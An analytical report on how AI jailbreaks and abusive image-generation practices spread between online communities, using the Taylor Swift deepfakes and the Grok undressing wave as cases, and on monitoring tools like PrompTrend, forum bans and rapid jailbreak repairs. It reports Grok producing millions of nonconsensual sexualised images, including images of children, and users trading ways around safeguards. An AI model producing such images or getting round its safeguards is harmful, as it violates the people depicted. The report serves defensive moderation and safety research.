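Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, traced the Swift images to a community on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that members made a sort of game of trying to get image generators to produce sexual pictures of famous women despite the tools' safeguards. Others complimented those who succeeded and asked how they had done it. The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January.

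According to the same article, a website for sexualised pictures of celebrities posted the images on 15 January. They appeared on the messaging app Telegram on 17 January and on X a day later. It isn't clear who moved them from one place to the next, but they may have passed through a website known for fake nude pictures of celebrities, since NBC New York noticed such a site's watermark on the images on X.

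The images went viral on X on Wednesday 24 January, almost a week after they first appeared there. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes The Verge, which reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, before X suspended the account. NBC reported 27 million views in 19 hours, so the exact audience is uncertain. People discussing the post then spread the images further, and X listed the subject as a trending topic in some regions.

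X blocked all searches for Swift's name for several days. The spread of the images slowed only after that, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. People had made the images with Designer, a free Microsoft tool. Platformer reports that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft announced further protections the following Monday.

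| Date in 2024 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | First explicit AI image of Swift in the 4chan thread | First appearance |
| 15 January | Images on a celebrity website | First crossing |
| 17 January | Images on Telegram | Second crossing |
| 18 January | Images on X | Third crossing |
| 24 January | One post starts to draw tens of millions of views | Peak |
| From about 25 January | X suspends the account and later blocks searches; Microsoft blocks keywords | Intervention |
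| 29 January | Microsoft announces further protections | Intervention |

The lead time was nine days from the first crossing and six from the images' arrival on X. A rule to warn moderators once an item had reached three communities would have triggered on 17 January, a week before the peak. Microsoft took a few hours to block the keywords and five days to announce its other measures, so a week would probably have been enough for both.

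The lead time may have been much shorter for the images that went viral. Reporters at 404 Media, whom Platformer also quotes, had seen those exact images on Telegram only a day before they spread widely on X. Those that appeared on 17 and 18 January may have been others from the same series. A moderator who tracked individual images might therefore have had one day's warning, while one who tracked all the fakes of Swift together would have had a week.

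The number of images in the 4chan community would have been a poor guide to whose images would spread widely. Graphika found that many actresses, singers and politicians featured there more often than Swift, so a moderator who ranked the targets by number of images would have put her some way down the list. The crossings to other sites did at least point to her. But Swift's fame could explain both the crossings and the huge audience, just as wide appeal could explain both for hashtags.

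### Grok, winter 2025–26

Anyone on X can prompt Grok by mentioning its public account in a post or reply, and Grok answers in the same thread. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the account gained the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. Editing had therefore been available for about eight months when the 2025–26 wave began.

Accounts of what changed in late December differ slightly. The Independent reports that on 29 December X offered users a feature for altering photos of real people. Fortune (2026) says Grok apparently began granting many requests to modify other people's pictures.

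Adult-content creators seem to have been the first to popularise the practice, by asking Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as marketing. This account comes from *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation*, published on 31 December 2025 by Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software. Almost immediately, other users began making similar requests about women who had not consented. The practice became abusive as it spread from the creators to other users, so a moderator who only counted requests might have missed the more important change.

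Also on 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company owns X and makes Grok, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000, and the daily count peaked at nearly 600,000.

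Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. For the Times, Conger and colleagues had AI models examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

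| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Estimate | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Clear cases without consent, in a brief look at Grok's photo feed | About 1 a minute | 1,440 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 3 million | 270,000 |
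| Genevieve Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 an hour | 160,000 |

The last three estimates agree fairly well despite using different definitions, though none could establish whether the people pictured had consented. Copyleaks' figure is less than a hundredth of any of the others, partly because it covers only obvious cases in a short stretch of the feed. It was the only one of the four available on 31 December, when a warning would have been most useful.

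The totals suggest that use had started to climb before Musk's post, though the post probably made the wave much larger. The Center counted about 4.6 million images of all kinds from 29 December, and the Times about 4.4 million from 31 December. If they counted the same way, Grok posted roughly 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day, compared with about 16,000 a day in the week before. Both totals are rounded, but even the smallest difference consistent with them would mean that daily use had at least doubled.

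X limited image requests on Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January (some outlets give 9 January), which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most such requests, according to Conger and colleagues, but its separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

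| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | Grok's public account can edit images | Technique becomes possible |
| Late December | Adult-content creators request pictures of themselves | First appearance |
| About 29 December | Other users target women who have not agreed | First crossing |
| 31 December | Musk shares a picture of himself | Broadcast to a very large audience |
| 31 December to 8 January | Up to nearly 600,000 images a day | Peak |
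| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits requests to paying users | Intervention |
| 14 January | X restricts edits of real people | Intervention |

A warning on 29 December would have come two days before the surge and at most ten days before the busiest day. X introduced its first restriction about ten days after the crossing. During the surge, each day of delay allowed around 200,000 more sexualised images of women.

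The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In about 50,000 of these, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. They confirmed that in 1,526 of those (3.05%), a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. The share was 2.94% after excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

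The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show that X cut the share. The Center counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that a person had confirmed. Fontana and colleagues also had no comparable data from before the restrictions. Their study shows that use had become fairly concentrated, with nine people making about a fifth of the confirmed requests.

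### What the company could have known

Campaigners foresaw the Grok wave by looking at what the tool could do, rather than by counting posts. In August 2025, more than four months before the surge, they sent a letter warning that xAI, the company behind Grok, was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", as Reuters reported in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*.

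More warning might not have changed much. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law had assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Center later estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

Canada's privacy commissioner has since found that X and xAI broke the law by launching the image tool without appropriate safeguards (Bryant, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*). The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. Ofcom, the British regulator, was also still investigating, having narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

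### Images and technique

Both timelines mostly track the spread of images, but a model maker needs to know how the technique for making them is spreading, which can be very different. Tens of millions of people saw a fake picture of Swift without learning how it was made. When the images had reached four places, the only known discussion of the technique was on 4chan and in a Telegram group. X could block searches for the images, but only Microsoft could stop its tool from producing more.

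Images can also be evidence of a technique that people are keeping to themselves, as Discord users did with the "Anarchy" prompts. Someone who hides a prompt may still show off the result, as the 4chan users did for compliments. A model maker that finds its tool's forbidden output on several sites can infer that a working technique exists and check its records for the requests, even if nobody has posted the technique where it can see it.

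The inference is weaker for text, because a paragraph of forbidden instructions could come from almost any model or from a person, whereas an image may contain a watermark or other traces of the tool that made it.

With Grok, the image and the technique spread together, because the request appeared just above the image in the same public thread. According to Fontana and colleagues, people previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo of the target, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. On X, these four steps became a single public act. Anyone who saw the result also saw what to type and that it had worked. The same kind of proof led Tensor Trust players to copy an attack after receiving it once.

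Most of the early requests weren't strictly jailbreaks, since Grok granted them. The Quint reports that people on Reddit and Discord shared requests that had produced explicit images and, once Grok blocked these, discussed ways around the block. A moderator who waited for this technique to appear on several platforms might therefore have been warned only after the public wave had peaked. The general idea was not unique to X, though, as the faked bikini picture on Reddit in late 2025 shows.

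### Two routes to a mass audience

The Swift images spread in a way that a measure of dispersion should detect. They started in a small group, passed through at least one other site and a messaging app, and then reached a platform where one post drew tens of millions of views. Each move took time, because somebody had to find the images in one place and post them in another. But no single moderator could easily see the whole route. X's staff couldn't see into private Telegram groups, and Microsoft could see what people made with Designer but not where they posted it, unless it went looking.

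The Grok wave did not need to spread between platforms. On 31 December, a moderator who treated each platform as one community would have found nearly all of the public images on X, so the entropy across platforms would have been close to zero. The hashtag predictor would in principle have done better, because it divided Twitter into many communities. X could have checked whether the people requesting these images on 29 and 30 December came from many parts of its network or mainly from the audience of adult-content creators. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

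Some evidence suggests that the practice could spread very easily between communities within X. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. If requests for images followed the same pattern, most of them appeared in front of the target's own readers, who might have had no connection with the person asking. Each target's thread could then have introduced the practice to a new community. However, the figures cover all mentions of Grok, including ordinary questions, so abusive requests could follow a different pattern.

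Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the images, which came from 8,500 users. That averages just over two each, so a few enthusiasts can't have produced most of them.

Jailbreaks probably spread more often by the Swift route, because people usually use chatbots in private and a jailbreak reaches others only if somebody posts it. The Grok route becomes more likely where a model answers in public, such as in a group chat or comment thread. Moderators there would do better to track the hourly rate of successful requests than to wait for them to appear on a second site.

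### The cases nobody traced

Both waves spread between communities before they peaked, but moderators can infer little from this about how reliable such spread would be as a warning. Researchers traced these two waves because they became famous. They did not investigate tactics that spread to several communities and then died out, so nobody can calculate how many warnings would have been false.

There must have been many sets of images that could have spread widely. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found abundant exchanges on 4chan between people who request such images and people who make them, with targets far beyond the famous cases. Suppose moderators treated a set of images reaching three communities as a warning,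 and that 100 sets did so in a year but only two reached a mass audience. Someone who studied only those two would find that the warning worked both times, although 98% of the warnings had been wrong.

Fame may also make the lead time look longer than it was, because investigators search old threads for the earliest example when a case matters to millions of people. On 6 January 2024, a moderator reading 4chan would have seen one more fake of a celebrity in a thread full of them. NBC still described the images' origin as unclear when they went viral.

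A fairer study would start with every woman whose images appeared in that 4chan community in January 2024. Researchers would record which sets of images reached Telegram, other websites or X within the next two weeks, then compare how many people eventually saw those sets with how many saw the rest. They would have to count views without copying or republishing the images. They would also need to compare women who were about equally well known, because the targets differ so much in fame.

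## Monitoring jailbreak forums, closing them and fixing the models

Moderators can learn how often an early warning would be wrong only if someone records jailbreak techniques while they are still obscure, including the many that never catch on. Tarek Gasmi and colleagues designed *PrompTrend* to do this. It checks Reddit, GitHub, Discord, Twitter and security forums every hour. Its design covers nearly everything a moderator would need to measure early spread between communities, but the parts that concern spread have hardly run yet.

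### What PrompTrend has measured so far

The software searches posts for 127 terms related to attacks on language models, then uses a language model to judge which results are relevant. It found 352 candidates from January to May 2025, and 198 different prompts remained after the team removed unreadable files and near-duplicates. That is about nine a week, few enough for one person to read.

The paper also describes filters that reduce 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities. If 2,800 is also a daily figure, the system would have found more than 400,000 vulnerabilities in five months. Even if it is a total, it is 14 times the number the team tested. These larger figures may describe what the system could handle, but all the results come from the small dataset.

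In its full design, PrompTrend would follow each technique across platforms, identify bridges, and retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Speed of spread would make up 15% of each prompt's risk score. The 2025 study did none of this. It leaves bridge detection to "future deployments", and its example of a jailbreak moving from forums through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to a mass audience on Reddit is hypothetical. The score used in the study gave equal weight to potential harm, sophistication and community engagement. A prompt could score high on engagement while staying on one Discord server.

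The data can't show which prompts later became popular either, because they are a snapshot. The published results list each of the 198 prompts under a single platform, with 85 from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub, 15 from security forums and none from Twitter. The team removed near-duplicates, which made sense for testing, but a measure of dispersion has to count copies on other platforms. It also planned to record every place where a prompt appeared. If the team kept that record, somebody could still count the platforms each prompt had reached by May 2025 and search for the same prompts today.

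Gasmi and colleagues tested whether the risk score predicted which prompts would work, not which would spread. Prompts rated moderate risk succeeded in 16.9% of tests, compared with 11.3% for those rated low risk. The team had moved the boundaries between ratings after noticing that the highest-scoring prompts worked less often than those just below them, so even this modest result needs checking on new prompts.

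### Where people share jailbreaks now

IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* draws on work by Open Measures, which tracks fringe platforms. It reports that people come across jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They also promote them on X, in posts that often link to Discord, though the researcher Ryan Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective impression than a finding from data.

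If this is right, a moderator would learn more from which communities a technique has reached than from how many. A move from a Discord server to 4chan puts it in front of newcomers. A move to Telegram may mean that someone is now selling it, and a seller has a reason to advertise widely while keeping the prompt secret. Counting the places where the advertisement appears would then greatly overstate how many people have the technique.

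Security companies find similar activity in places that are harder to watch. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 in forums, GitHub projects, Telegram channels and direct messages. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* mentions a post about Fable 5 on a dark-web forum on 10 June 2026, the day after the model's release. Bitsight and ZeroFox both sell such monitoring, so they have an interest in presenting the threat as serious, but Stevens says that much of the early talk was unverified and that the prompts often didn't work.

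Some of these groups are large. In April 2026 the Guardian reported on a jailbreaking server with almost 9,000 members. PrompTrend monitors only public Discord servers, and a model maker that follows the same rule will miss any server that requires an invitation.

### Counting communities when some are hidden

Hidden servers obviously make a technique look less widespread than it is. How much this matters depends on what share of communities the moderator can see. If there are *N* communities, *V* of them visible, and a technique has reached *k* of them at random, the probability of seeing it in exactly *j* is

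$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{V}{j}\binom{N-V}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where each bracket is the number of ways to choose the lower number of communities from the upper one.

Suppose there are 12 communities, a moderator can see four of them, and a technique has reached six. On average, the moderator will see it in two. If the rule is to warn when a technique appears in three visible communities, it would catch this one only 27% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two would catch it 73% of the time, but a technique that had reached only two communities would set off a false alarm 9% of the time. So a moderator who sees only some communities can still use dispersion, as long as the threshold allows for the ones they can't see.

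That calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that techniques are equally likely to reach visible and hidden communities. Suppose one technique has reached only three public forums, while another has reached one public forum and eight private servers. The moderator would rank the first above the second, and changing the threshold would not correct the ranking.

Hidden servers can also make a technique look more dispersed than it is. If members of one private server post the same prompt in four public forums on the same afternoon, a moderator may count four independent adoptions when there was only one source.

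Two monitoring teams could estimate how many servers they are missing the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 30 jailbreak servers, the other finds 20, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100. Together the teams have found 44, so about 56 remain undiscovered. In practice both teams would tend to find the large, well-advertised servers, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

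Even when a jailbreak prompt spreads on a private server, the model maker receives it once somebody uses it on the model. The company can't tell which community the user belongs to, but it can count how many apparently unconnected accounts have started sending similar prompts. This count measures use directly, which is closer than the number of posts to what a moderator wants to predict.

### Watching people who mean no harm

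Some people use jailbreaks without trying to get anything dangerous out of a model. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) describe social media users who jailbreak political bots, and argue that this is a nonviolent way to calm a conflict. A prompt that exposes bots might appear in dozens of unrelated threads within a day, which would give it very high dispersion, but there would be no reason to stop it.

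Security researchers could cause false alarms too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the company concerned, and that most existing channels require overly broad non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who gives up on those channels may publish the finding on X, GitHub and Reddit. Software that looks for people who act as bridges between communities would then flag the researcher. If the platform closed the account, other researchers would have a reason to stop publishing.

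Moderators can monitor dispersion without keeping a file on each person, because they need only the place and date of each post and a way to tell whether the same account posted twice. PrompTrend replaces account names with codes that stay the same for each source, which allows this counting without displaying anyone's name. The protection is only partial, because somebody with a list of usernames could generate the codes and look for matches unless the method includes a secret key.

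Finding bridges is more intrusive because it requires singling out individuals and following them from one site to another. It also seems less necessary, since a model maker that can fix a technique has little need to know who brought it from Discord to Reddit.

### What happens when a platform closes a forum

A platform can respond to a warning by closing the forum where a technique is spreading. The best evidence on closures comes from research on hate speech. In June 2015 Reddit banned five forums for harassment (Roberts, 2015, *Reddit bans groups over harassment, raising questions of censorship*). *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to study two forums that Reddit banned in 2015, one that mocked fat people and one that was racist.

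More of the banned forums' users left Reddit than the researchers would have expected without the bans. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech in those forums didn't rise significantly. The bans worked for Reddit, though the researchers couldn't tell what the people who left did elsewhere.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two banned Reddit communities that set up their own websites. These were r/Incels and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit banned in June 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*). Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, so that community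 may have become more extreme as it shrank.

Johnson and colleagues (2019) were more pessimistic in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology*. They mapped hate groups across several platforms and found that the network quickly formed new links after a platform removed some members. Their mathematical model predicts that action on one platform alone can make matters worse by driving people into "dark pools" elsewhere.

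These results are partly encouraging for efforts to limit jailbreaks. If closing a forum reduces the number of newcomers, fewer people will come across a technique by chance. Losing casual members should slow a technique that spreads by simple contagion, in which every new reader is a possible user.

The comparison has limits, though. Hate speech needs an audience, so moving to a small website defeats much of its purpose, while a jailbreak works just as well when someone finds it in a server with ten members. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could also detect hate speech in other forums by its vocabulary, but when a jailbreak moves to a private server, there is no public text to search.

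### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit closed its largest jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum had over 229,000 members and that a notice cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* also says Reddit banned the forum under its "don't break the site" rule.

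It isn't clear what prompted Reddit's decision. The faked bikini picture that Reddit removed after WIRED's enquiry had appeared in this forum. The Star describes the forum as a hub for prompts that altered clothing in photographs. But Reddit cited its rule about breaking the site, not the one about intimate images. Some users suspected the company was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

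According to PiunikaWeb, former members were soon filling Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking intended to override safety controls and let X close the accounts of people who do it.

The ban closed a forum with 229,000 members that could introduce a technique to many people at once, but it also made early warning harder. Anyone could read the forum, including the companies whose models its members were attacking. The Guardian's server has about 4% as many members, so a moderator would have to find many servers like it to see as much.

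The ban also makes it harder to compare techniques from before and after it. For example, a technique that would have appeared in four public forums in November 2025 might appear in one public forum and three private servers in January. Its measured dispersion would be one instead of four, although it had spread just as far, and a predictor trained on the earlier data would miss it.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the ban reduced the use of jailbreaks. OpenAI or Google could find out from their own records for the weeks before and after 18 December. They could compare how often people used techniques discussed mainly in the banned forum with how often they used techniques that had circulated elsewhere. If use of the first group fell much more, the ban probably helped. If both fell equally, a change to the model is a more likely explanation.

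### Fixing a technique from one example

A model maker can instead try to stop the technique from working. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this can be done with very few examples. It used six techniques against three models that are now old, including GPT-4o. Each model had a guard, a second model that reads every request first and can block it.

Their best method took one successful prompt for each technique and had a language model write 1,000 attempts in the same style, with different forbidden requests. The researchers then trained the guard on these imitations and on harmless requests. The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% on average, and by 93.6% on altered versions that the guard had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

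Across the original and altered attacks, about 12% succeeded when the method used no imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it used all of them. Another method, which needed fewer resources, had a language model write text patterns to block. It worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the altered ones. This is a practical reason to define a technique as a family of prompts rather than an exact text.

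These results weaken the case for a model maker to wait until a technique has spread before working on a fix. Seeing the technique in a fourth forum may make it look more likely to become widespread, but the company could have started work when it saw the first prompt. Prompts from new places can still help if people there have changed the wording, since most of the defences improved with more examples.

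The test was easier than the real task in some ways. The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, but real attackers can probe the new guard until something gets through. The method also starts from a known jailbreak prompt, so the company must first find one. Peng and colleagues add that a quick repair is a poor defence when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. A quick repair works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when people try a new technique on minor requests first.

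### How long do real repairs take?

AI companies rarely publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks. The best-documented recent case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique and government researchers had tested the classifier, so the repair took at most three weeks.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the company moved quickly to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic says it did, even though the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't also do. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says the government acted after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it.

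Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it runs a programme through which researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Direct reports like these give better early warning than forums when the discoverer wants the company to know, because they can arrive before the technique has spread.

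A fix can also fail to last. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher reported two working jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock-market launch, the researcher retried one of them, called "Inception", and says exactly the same prompts still worked. The CERT Coordination Center had warned about a technique of that name in April 2025, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Malwarebytes reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw that let a prompt get round its image safeguards, but the security company Mindgard made small changes to the prompt and still got concerning results.

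To compare these times with an early warning, let *L* be the lead time, *D* the delay before a moderator notices the warning sign, and *R* the time the response takes. The time to spare is then

$$T = L - D - R$$

The fake images of Taylor Swift had reached three communities seven days before the peak. If a moderator had noticed them after a day, a keyword block that took a few hours would have been in place almost six days before the peak. A fix to the model that took three weeks would have arrived 15 days after it.

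Jailbreak techniques may allow more time to respond than images do, since the large clusters in JailbreakHub kept gaining prompts for 208 days on average. Even a repair that misses the peak could prevent months of further use. But waiting for wider spread can take longer than the repair. The "Basic" cluster took 32 days to appear beyond its first forum, so a company that began a three-week repair when the cluster first appeared could have finished it before the cluster spread.

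After developers fix a model against one jailbreak, attackers have to find another, and experts can do this quickly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. The UK AI Security Institute broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours to break the second. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the same institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

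These times come from specialists, and most forum users only copy what others have found. The comparison between ten minutes and seven hours is therefore a good argument for blocking public techniques. Doing so may stop people who rely on copying, though a determined expert will still get through.

### When is it better to fix everything?

A forecast is useful only if it changes what the moderator does. If 1% of techniques become widespread and a predictor is as accurate as the blog-meme method was after 24 hours, about 10.4% of the techniques it flags will become widespread, compared with 0.09% of those it doesn't flag. The table shows the average harm a company would prevent through repairs, divided by the total burden of those repairs, which includes harmless requests blocked by mistake.

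| Harm from a widespread technique, relative to the cost of a repair | Flagged techniques | Unflagged techniques | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.5 | 0.004 | Fix neither |
| 50 times | 5.2 | 0.04 | Fix only flagged techniques |
| 2,000 times | 208 | 1.8 | Fix both |

With these figures, the forecast affects the decision only when the harm from a widespread technique is between about 10 and 1,140 times the cost of a repair. Below that range no repair is worthwhile, and above it the company should fix every technique that works. The calculation assumes that a repair stops all of the harm and that a technique does no harm unless it becomes widespread. The second assumption is wrong for a jailbreak that would help one person carry out a serious attack. A company should fix that jailbreak even if nobody else is likely to use it.

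Fixing everything is more realistic if most circulating prompts don't work on current models. In PrompTrend's tests, only 2.0% of attempts drew a clearly harmful answer, and only 16.9% of the methods of altering a prompt worked to any real extent on more than one family of models. PrompTrend collected about nine new prompts a week, and a company that tested them on its own models might find very few that required a fix. It would find more if it could also see private servers.

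The main argument against fixing every jailbreak is that the fixes can make the model worse for ordinary users. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before. If every fix adds a few such errors, a company that makes one a week could end up with a noticeably less useful model. Peng and colleagues tested only six techniques at once, so their results are weak evidence of what happens after a hundred.

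Even if a company quickly trains its models against every attack it sees, they will still be vulnerable to techniques that nobody has posted. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the researcher Jasmine Cui says that this approach amounts to giving models a list of things not to do, and no such list can be complete.

Forecasts would be more useful for deciding what to fix first. CNAS proposes that the government judge a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from a single skilled team to anyone who reads an openly published prompt. Anthropic's discoverability criterion is similar, and both describe how available a technique is now. If two techniques were equally dangerous and equally available, dispersion might indicate which one more people would have a month later.

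Volunteer moderators and platform staff can't make a technique stop working, so they need a forecast more than model makers do. They can only remove posts, restrict accounts or close forums, and each of these harms people who have done nothing wrong.

### Models that anyone can download

Neither approach works well for open-weight models. Their makers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can download them, run the model privately and alter it. Davies says safeguards have improved much less for these models because attackers can remove them directly. The maker can improve the next version but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

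Forecasting is also harder. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak, and can share the altered model instead of a prompt. A single download page could then serve users from every community, so the number of downloads would matter more than the number of forums that mention the model. The maker also receives no record of what people ask a model running on their own computers.

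People can also switch to such a model when a company's safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also edited reports with ChatGPT, and these suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider operation ran AI models on its own equipment.

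Stopping a jailbreak from spreading changes little if a freely available model will already answer the same question. If only the most capable closed models can answer it, their makers can still limit access, so an early warning or a quick repair is more useful. This remains true only until an open-weight model can answer it too.
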